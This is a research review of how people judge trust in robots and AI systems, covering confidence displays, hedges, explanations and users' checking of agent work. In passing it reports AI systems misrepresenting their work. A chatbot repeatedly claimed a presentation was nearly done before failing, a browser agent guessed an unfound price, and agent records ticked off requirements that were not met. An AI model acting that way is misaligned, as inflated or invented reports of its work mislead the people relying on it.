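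Participants then filled in a twelve-item questionnaire on trust in automation and received their pay, worth about $3, as five coins. They could put any number of coins into the robot. The researchers told them that it might return up to three times as much or keep everything. (It always returned one coin more than it received.)

| Movement | Trust (1–7) | Coins given (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised | 4.6 | 2.8 |
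| Regular swing | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Random | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Synchronised movement produced significantly higher trust ratings than either alternative, but the differences in coins weren't significant. Bartkowski and colleagues observed that people treated the game as gambling, and the sums were small. With 17 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of half a coin.

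One problem with reading the ratings as an effect of interactivity on trust is that one of the twelve items asked whether people were familiar with the system, which isn't the same as trusting it. The median answer was 5 for the synchronised robot, which had copied people for three minutes, and 1 for each of the others. If the averages were similar to these medians, this item alone added about a third of a point to the synchronised robot's overall score, nearly half the gap between synchronised movement and a regular swing.

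The instructions are a bigger problem, because the researchers asked everyone to check how the robot reacted to their movements, but only the synchronised robot reacted. The other robots may have seemed broken. If so, the experiment partly measured how the robot's performance affects trust, which the meta-analyses had already shown to be important.

Synchrony is also only one kind of interactivity. A packing arm that stops when a hand comes into its path responds to the worker without copying them. The worker may not trust the arm more for stopping, and any added trust may not extend to its label readings.

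Gestures are another kind of responsive movement. In *An Immersive Investment Game to Study Human-Robot Trust* (Zörner, Arts and colleagues, 2021), people played an investment game with two humanoid robots on an imaginary space mission. Non-verbal communication made the robots seem more human-like and more alive, and it raised trust. People's stated trust correlated with their behaviour in the game at 0.43, so one accounted for about 18% of the variation in the other. This is a closer match than in *In Sync*, where ratings and coins had no significant correlation, but people's stated trust could still differ a lot from their behaviour.

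The robots' non-verbal communication raised three impressions at once, so the result doesn't show which one affected trust. As with the robot waiter, people may have trusted the robots more just because the robots were easier to follow.

### Acting alone and learning

There doesn't seem to be an experiment that changes only how autonomous a robot is and measures trust in it. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) lists level of autonomy among the factors that affect trust, but classes it as a matter of performance. This makes sense, because a more autonomous robot usually does more of the work. In Waytz and colleagues' driving simulator, for example, the self-driving car was more autonomous than the ordinary car, but it also took over the driving.

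Acting without a prompt can lower trust if people see it as a fault. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, a robot system sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. Soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it to be safe. Unprompted movement meets the criterion of autonomy, but here it didn't raise trust. *In Sync* also found slightly lower trust scores for random movement than for a regular swing, although the difference wasn't significant. A robot that acts by itself may need a visible purpose before people trust it more for doing so.

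A designer could isolate the effect of autonomy by having two groups of workers use the same packing arm with the same movements. The designer would tell one group that software decides when the arm moves, and the other that an operator next door decides. Both groups would be told that the same software reads the labels. If the groups accepted different numbers of readings, autonomy would be a likely cause, but some workers might also have assumed that the operator was checking the labels.

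The evidence on adaptability has the same gap, and adaptability is harder to test because a robot that learns normally also gets better at its job. People may trust it more simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe a planning method, trust-POMDP, in which a robot estimates how far its partner trusts it and chooses its actions accordingly. It can try to raise trust when the partner relies on it too little and lower trust when the partner relies on it too much. The robot adapts in order to improve the team's results, which doesn't show whether people trust a robot more because they can see it adapting.

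A better test would pair up the workers. When the first worker corrects their arm, the arm changes how it handles that type of box. The second worker's arm makes the same changes at the same times, whatever the second worker does. Psychologists call this a yoked control. Both workers would see an equally accurate arm, but only the first would see it learn from their corrections.

### A robot in the room

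A robot's physical presence has clearer effects than its autonomy or adaptability. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011), Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues asked people to help a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed move books. People greeted the robot and cooperated with ordinary requests in both cases. But they were more likely to obey an odd instruction, to put books in the rubbish bin, when the robot was in the room, and they also kept a greater distance from it.

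In *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (2015), Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments and found that robots were generally more persuasive, and made a better impression, when they were in the room than when people saw them on a screen. People responded to a robot on a screen much as they did to a virtual character. So the advantage seems to come from sharing a space with the robot rather than from merely knowing it has a body. Li compared only the direction of the effects, so the review doesn't show how large the advantage is.

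A packing arm is always in the room, so its readings may be more persuasive than the same readings from a distant computer. This would be a general shift, in the first section's terms, if it applied to good and bad readings alike. The book experiment doesn't test for such a shift, because someone may throw away a book out of politeness, or because they assume the experimenter wants it gone, without believing anything the robot told them.

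### Eyes and a name on an industrial robot

Human-like features can make an industrial robot seem less reliable, as Linda Onnasch and Clara Laudine Hildebrandt reported in *Impact of Anthropomorphic Robot Design on Trust and Attention in Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (2021). The features they tested didn't raise trust, and drew people's eyes away from the parts of the workspace that mattered for the task. When the robot worked without faults, its design didn't significantly affect how people behaved towards it.

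*The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* (2020) describes an experiment similar to the packing arm. Roesler and Onnasch analysed results from 44 people who each worked with a one-armed industrial robot called Sawyer. The robot shone a light into a box of LEGO bricks, as if checking its contents, and handed the box over. The participant used the bricks to build a mock circuit board and compared the result with a model. For half the participants, the robot had moving eyes on its display and the instructions introduced it as a colleague named Tom. For the others, the display showed the manufacturer's logo and the instructions described the robot as a tool.

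People rated the tool's reliability at 83 out of 100 on average, and Tom's at 74. Overall trust was 80 for the tool and 72 for Tom, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The difference in ratings had no visible effect on behaviour. Roesler and Onnasch timed how long people took to build and check each board, expecting people to check less if they trusted the robot. The times didn't differ significantly between Tom and the tool. But they are a poor measure of reliance, because people were presumably getting faster at building, which would hide any small change in how carefully they checked. Building times fell from about 18 seconds at the start to 12 by the end, even though the robot had made two mistakes by then.

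It is also unclear why the eyes and the name lowered the ratings. When participants saw the robot before the task, they rated Tom as hardly more human-like than the tool (1.9 against 1.7 on a five-point scale, not a significant difference), so seeing Tom as a person is unlikely to explain the result. The eyes may have looked like decoration, because they moved as if they were looking at something while a light on the gripper appeared to do the checking. A worker might then reasonably doubt that other parts of the robot had a real function.

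A robot's appearance may matter more than its name. In Roesler's later experiment, 51 people solved a puzzle under the direction of an industrial arm. The instructions described the arm either as a colleague named Paul or as a tool with the model name PR-5, but it looked the same in both cases. Trust and perceived reliability didn't differ significantly. But people felt they understood better how Paul worked, scoring its transparency at 3.0 against 2.6 on a four-point scale, even though Paul gave them no more information about itself than PR-5 did.

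That false sense of understanding could matter for an embodied display, because a worker who thinks they understand the arm may be less likely to ask what its pause means. The finding needs to be replicated, though, since the experiment was smaller than Roesler had planned and the framing again did not make the robot seem significantly more human-like.

In other studies, human-like design either had no significant effect on trust or lowered it. *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots* reports on 65 people who assembled products with a robot in a virtual factory. Their trust grew as they worked with the robot, but it didn't differ significantly between human-like and mechanical versions. In *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020) asked 228 people about imagined robots and found that respondents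 trusted technical-looking production robots more than human-like ones. Together with the 2021 meta-analysis, this suggests that human-like design suits jobs where people expect some social contact, which don't include reading labels.

### Almost human

A robot can also look too human. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they are almost but not quite human and suddenly seem eerie. Mori called this drop in liking the uncanny valley.

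The effect on people's feelings can be large. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021) pooled 247 effects in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* and found an average of 1.01 on a scale similar to d, which is larger than any of the effects on trust in the 2011 meta-analysis. But the studies measured how threatening, likeable or eerie something seemed, and many of them used images made for the purpose, such as distorted faces.

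The pattern is less certain for actual robots. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 49 studies (3,556 participants) that used Bartneck and colleagues' questionnaire on how people see robots. Very few of the studies included a highly human-like robot, so the meta-analysis couldn't establish whether people's liking drops for such robots.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that covered both eeriness and trust. Many reported that eeriness reduced trust, but others found no significant effect. Most of the studies used still pictures or imagined situations, and most measured trust by asking people about it.

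Some of the studies couldn't have tested how the uncanny valley affects trust, because they never produced one. To show an uncanny valley, researchers need at least three levels of human-likeness, preferably five or more, with separate ratings of how human each one looks, and discomfort has to peak for robots that look almost human. A study that compares one plain robot with one odd-looking android can't show whether people reacted to the android's near-human appearance or just found it ugly.

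Even if people do trust almost-human robots less, the packing arm doesn't look nearly human enough to fall in the uncanny valley. A camera head that turns towards the worker's hands makes it only a little more lifelike. Eeriness is a greater concern for displays like the robot face in the previous section, which showed health risks by looking ill.

### After a mistake

One mistake can change trust more than a robot's design does. In Roesler's puzzle experiment, a single wrong instruction from the arm lowered average trust from 85 to 64 out of 100, whether the arm was called Paul or PR-5. Everyone noticed the mistake because they had to press a mock emergency button to stop the robot. In the LEGO experiment, two boxes with a wrong brick lowered perceived reliability from 84 to 71, which was more than the difference between Tom and the tool.

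In *Almost Human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether human-like machines lose less trust when they fail. People received advice from a computer, an on-screen character or a human, and the advice gradually got worse. Trust fell more slowly the more human-like the source was, especially when people were less certain. When the sources tried to repair trust as a person might, the differences between them largely disappeared.

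None of the sources in the other studies was a robot. Maehigashi and colleagues compared a robot with an AI and a person, but their experiment adds little support. Trust initially dropped more for the AI than for the person, and the drop for the robot didn't differ significantly from either.

By contrast, two other results suggest that mistakes reduce trust more when a robot is human-like or expressive. Onnasch and Hildebrandt found that after a failure, trust behaviour declined more steeply for the human-like industrial robot than for the plain one. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes a recent study that tracked people's brain activity, hormone levels and stated trust as they talked with a robot, and counted how often they changed a decision to match its suggestion.

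Perhaps the type of mistake explains the disagreement. People might forgive a human-like robot for an error they could have made themselves, but not for an absurd one. Roesler and Onnasch designed their experiment to test this. In some boxes the robot had let through a light grey brick instead of a dark grey one, and in others it had let through a bright pink brick. People agreed that the grey mistake was easier to make, but the loss of trust didn't depend significantly on the colour of the brick or on whether the robot was Tom. The experiment had only about 11 people for each combination, so it would have missed anything but a large difference.

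Another difference is that De Visser and colleagues' sources got worse gradually, whereas the industrial robots failed suddenly after a run of perfect work. A gradual decline gives people time to make excuses for a source they like, which might explain the pattern, but nobody seems to have compared gradual and sudden failures with the same robot.

Trust that survives a mistake isn't always good. Suppose the packing arm's camera lens gets dirty, and from then on half its readings are wrong. A worker who stops accepting readings after 4 boxes will let through about 2 wrong ones, while a more forgiving worker who takes 20 boxes to stop will let through about 10. But if a single torn label caused the mistake, the forgiving worker is right to keep accepting readings, and the other will waste time opening boxes. The worker needs to be able to tell a dirty lens from a torn label, and a friendly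 appearance won't help with that.

### Following a faulty robot

People sometimes do what a robot asks even when they trust it less. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), by Maha Salem and colleagues, 40 people visited a house with a robot that either worked properly or made mistakes. According to Roesler and Onnasch, people thought the faulty robot was less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to cooperate with it. Some of the robot's requests were very odd, such as pouring orange juice into a plant.

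Roesler and Onnasch suspect that the oddness of the request was the problem, because a visitor who hears it may conclude that it is part of the experiment and play along. They also cite a more realistic study by Sarkar and colleagues, in which an industrial robot made zero, one or two errors and not even the ratings of trustworthiness changed significantly. The researchers attributed this to the complex environment and difficult task.

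In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in a simulated fire. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those who had just seen it get lost. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't go back to the door they had come in through.

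This is a striking example of over-reliance, but it doesn't show that people followed the robot because it seemed like an agent. The study didn't compare the robot with a faulty illuminated arrow, which people might also have followed because they look for any instruction in smoke and noise. The robot was labelled as an emergency guide, so participants may have thought it was made for exactly this situation, even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. They may also have trusted the university not to put them in danger.

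After a bad week, factory workers may say in a survey that they have lost faith in the packing arm, yet still not check its readings. The survey alone therefore doesn't show whether they are checking them.

### Trust in the robot or in its data

Most of these studies couldn't have detected a change in how far people believe a robot's data. Hancock and colleagues found that researchers almost always measured trust with a questionnaire, once, after an interaction. Newer work isn't much more consistent in how it defines and measures trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 articles and found that ten didn't define trust, nine measured it with questions the researchers had written themselves for the study, and only seven used a validated scale.

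The items on these scales cover many things besides data. The scale used in the LEGO experiment had items on the robot's motion, speed, safety and gripper. A worker could give the arm the top rating on all four and still doubt its reading of every label.

Participants also rarely had much to lose. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* points out that researchers often define trust as making oneself vulnerable but overlook vulnerability in their experiments. Participants in *In Sync* risked about $3, and a wrong LEGO brick could not harm anyone. This may be one reason human-like features and synchronised movement changed people's ratings more clearly than they changed people's actions.

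In studies that measured how people use a machine's advice, the quality of the advice seems to matter most. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which people said they trusted an adviser more when it looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. The pill-packing experiment found almost the reverse: people's behavior clearly differed, but how far they said they trusted the robot did not. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Kulms and Kopp changed what the adviser looked like, while the hesitating arm in the pill-packing experiment changed how precisely people could read the robot's confidence.

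Of these robot studies, an experiment with iCub, a child-sized humanoid, comes closest to testing whether people believe the data a robot reports. Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, asked 56 adults questions with no obvious answer and recorded whether they switched from their own answer to the robot's. Some questions were functional, such as which of two similar objects was heavier, and others were social, such as which item best suited a particular situation.

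People adopted the robot's answer more often on functional questions than on social ones. The few who followed it on social questions followed it less on functional ones, so believing a robot's measurements doesn't seem to lead people to take its advice on social matters. It made no difference whether people saw the robot as a partner or a competitor, how much they liked to be in control, or how they felt about robots influencing people.

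This suggests that people would trust a packing arm more when it weighs boxes than when it recommends gifts. But everyone in the experiment dealt with the same humanoid robot, so we can't tell whether they would have trusted an ordinary scale less.

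## How do people judge how far to rely on an AI system's output?

People who ask a question of a language model, an AI system that answers in written text, often can't tell whether the answer is right. Like the worker with a closed box, they have to rely on other cues, such as how sure the answer sounds, how long it is, whether it comes with an explanation or sources, and how well the system has done before. Some of these cues track accuracy much better than others, and people are easily swayed by some of the worst ones.

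### A confidence number

The most direct cue is the system's confidence stated as a number, such as "90% confident". *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which people did better at a task when they could see this number. But it helps only if people act on it and it is calibrated, meaning that answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time.

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. As in the packing example, checking an answer takes one minute and acting on a wrong one wastes five, so accepting an answer without checking it makes sense only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The table compares some invented displays.

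| Confidence shown | What the user does | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | Accepts all 100 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| 70% on every answer | Checks all 100 | 100 |
| 70% on every answer, but the user ignores it | Accepts all 100 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| 90% on 60 answers and 40% on 40, both accurate | Accepts 60, checks 40 | 6 × 5 + 40 = 70 |

A user who believes the 90% display expects to lose 50 minutes to 10 wrong answers, but loses 150 minutes to 30. Checking every answer would have been quicker. Correcting the number to 70% saves 50 minutes, but only if the user then starts checking. A user who has learned from experience that "90%" means about 70% doesn't need the correction. The last display works best because it also separates better answers from worse ones. Showing 70% for every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which ones to check.

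When an AI system displays 90% confidence, it may well be right only 70% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

Better models don't always state their confidence more accurately either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the flat 90% display scores 0.25, the same as marking every answer 50%. The flat 70% display scores 0.21 and the split display 0.15. The most accurate model tested wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones, though two models beat the human tester.

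Showing uncertainty in finer detail can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people saw uncertainty marked for single tokens (words or pieces of words), for relations within the answer, or for the answer as a whole. Token-level markings made people agree with the AI more without helping them spot errors. With relation-level markings, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves.

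### "I'm not sure, but..."

Chatbots usually don't give a number for their confidence, so people have to judge it from the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) varied the opening phrase of answers to trivia questions and measured how often people would rely on the answers.

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
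| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

People clearly understand the two ends of this scale. The middle is less consistent, since "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" mean almost the same thing but differ by 28 points. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 ratings, so the gaps are approximate.

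Kim and colleagues tested hedges on more realistic answers in 2023. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other resource. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of the groups that saw AI answers, half the answers began with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

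| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI, personal hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |

Compared with no hedges, personal hedges (those using "I") significantly lowered people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't significant, but the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly on either measure. People who saw personal hedges were also less keen to use the system. The word "I" didn't make the system seem more human, but it may have mattered because it suggested that the uncertainty came from the system itself. Of the people who saw personal hedges, 21% attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limits,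 compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people can't have become more accurate by learning from them which answers to doubt. The hedges more likely prompted people to check the answers. In the personal-hedge group, 34% of people said they did their own web search when an answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't.

The people without AI did slightly better than any other group, but this system was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, the figures in the table imply that unhedged answers would start to help once the system was right about 75% of the time, and answers with personal hedges at about 58%. Many current models would exceed both accuracy levels on questions like these, so the result is better evidence about hedging than about whether to use AI for medical questions.

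Later work suggests that the bigger problem is how rarely models hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews findings that models tend to sound decisive rather than express uncertainty. In a 2023 study, models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) suggests that the problem extends beyond English.

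### The gap between a model's confidence and its reader's

A language model's internal probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones even when its wording doesn't. For a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can sometimes read these probabilities, but users normally see only the text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the two. Across their main experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions and a model's answer to each, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

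The researchers scored the models' probabilities and the readers' estimates in two ways. For calibration error, they sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The flat 90% display in the example has an error of 0.2, and the flat 70% display has none. The other measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With ties counted as half, the split display scores about 0.79.

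Readers given the models' ordinary explanations had a much larger calibration error than the models did, and were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUC, model's probabilities | AUC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The calibration result may exaggerate people's overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right. Someone with a fair idea of how well these models usually did would therefore have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUC scores, though, because a person who expects too much of every answer can still rank the answers by how likely they are to be right.

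In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers trusted the explanations more when they sounded surer, as one would hope. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a single line, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single line).

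The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where it did. Readers' calibration and AUC both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you have nothing better to replace it with. In the medical experiment people could search the web, which may be why hedges helped them.

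One possible reason for the mismatch is that developers often train these models using people's ratings of answers, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this could teach models to produce text that is more convincing than it should be, but they didn't test the idea.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations mostly make people agree more with an AI's answers, even though explanations give them more to check for mistakes. They asked 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta gave four right and four wrong answers, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. People could click the links but not do their own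 searches.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they mainly increased reliance overall. They also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask one if there was no explanation, but only 28% did if there was. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

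Even so, 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people ended up with the right answer 20% of the time without sources, 24% with sources they didn't open, and 37% when they opened at least one. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so opening links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. If links are broken or irrelevant, people who don't open them could easily trust the answer more for no good reason. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign of accuracy.

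A careful reader can sometimes catch a mistake from the answer alone. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference. Still, 70% is a high rate of agreement with answers that contradict themselves. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used short videos and found that what people have heard about language models may also matter.

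### After seeing it make mistakes

These cues would all matter less if people knew the system's track record. How people respond to a cue depends partly on what else they could rely on.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, often their own. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including some errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did.

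The findings are compatible, because people in the second project generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Other research found that people trust algorithms less on tasks that seem subjective. Similarly, people in the iCub experiment followed the robot more on questions about weight than on social questions. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

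Errors don't seem to deter regular chatbot users much. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it repeatedly indicated that the work was almost done. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much elsewhere in her life. A medical student who received a made-up figure in investment advice wasn't bothered because he had never expected the chatbot to be reliable.

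This doesn't show that people forgive AI errors in general. The study included only daily users, so it left out anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. People can also keep using a chatbot without believing its next answer. The medical student could in principle use one every day and check everything it says, although Beacock and colleagues report that the error hadn't made him more cautious.

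### Checking an AI agent's work

AI agents carry out a task through many steps, such as writing and testing a program or searching several websites. Their users have a lot more to check than a single answer, and often haven't watched the work happen.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. The table covers the 71 cases with usable results.

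| What people did about the hidden defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it this way | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total fixed to 28 of 71. Almost everyone did some checking, so laziness isn't the main explanation. The biggest drop came from checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

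People's confidence was almost no guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the fixing. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

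A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The share of defects people fixed also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier code had done. One participant said that seeing this made them suspect the tasks contained traps. Someone at work would have no reason to expect planted defects, and might not stay as suspicious.

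Showing people how an AI agent did its work may not be enough for them to spot its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of this approach, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent had guessed a ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

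The second study compared ways of summarising finished work. People recognised wrong results 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between formats, but people who accepted wrong results often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan doesn't show that the agent carried out each step properly, and people can easily miss mistakes in those steps when a flowchart draws their attention to the plan.

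In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with links to the full record of the agent's actions. People found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%). When they wrongly accepted a result, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one. The new design put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. The researchers suspect the ticks added to the false confidence.

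Users also have to decide when to check a system's work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested nine agent systems and found that most ran whole tasks by themselves, while some let the user pause and take over. Being able to pause doesn't help users decide when to do so. The coding study suggests that people who wait until they feel unsure will miss many defects, because its participants felt nearly as confident about the code they had failed to fix as about the code they had fixed.

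## Do people rely more on an AI system that seems to have a mind?

People tend to rely more on an AI system if they think it is intelligent, but not if they think it can feel. Making a system seem more human usually changes how people describe it but has little effect on how they use its answers. In one recent experiment, however, a warmer chatbot led people to agree with more wrong answers.

Most of these studies are about mind perception, meaning whether a system seems to think or feel, rather than whether it seems to act by itself.

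### Thinking and feeling

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people in the United States which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each of 40 answers, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own.

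Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other capacities. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten capacities related to intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. Consciousness averaged 22, and 43% of participants gave it the lowest possible rating.

When the advice differed from their own answer, people switched 58% of the time. The table shows how their ratings of ChatGPT's mind related to how often they switched and how much they said they trusted its advice.

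| Relation | Estimate | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and switching | coefficient 0.31 | 635 |
| Experience and switching | coefficient −1.04 | 108 |
| Consciousness and switching | correlation −0.10 | 0.47 |
| Consciousness and stated trust on this task | correlation 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Consciousness and stated trust in general | correlation 0.25 | about 44,000 |

A Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply the odds that a relation exists, so a factor below 1 lowers those odds. The factor of 0.47, which covers relations in either direction, is inconclusive. The factor for a positive relation alone was 0.02, which cuts the odds to a fiftieth of what they were. This is strong evidence that people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious didn't take more of its advice, although they did say they trusted it more in general.

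The coefficient of 0.31 means that people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence ten points higher switched about three percentage points more often. The coefficient for experience is harder to interpret, because the model also includes the two ratings multiplied together, with a coefficient of 0.01. If the researchers entered the ratings as raw scores, each extra point of experience changes the switching rate by

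−1.04 + 0.01 × (intelligence rating)

percentage points. The −1.04 then applies only to someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero. At the average intelligence rating of 59, the change is about −0.45, or anywhere from −0.75 to −0.15 given the rounding of the 0.01.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. This resembles the earlier argument that a worker would trust a packing arm less if it seemed to have moods. But the researchers measured people's beliefs without trying to change them, so other differences between the participants could explain the result. For example, people who often used social AI apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT was more conscious and also took less of its advice.

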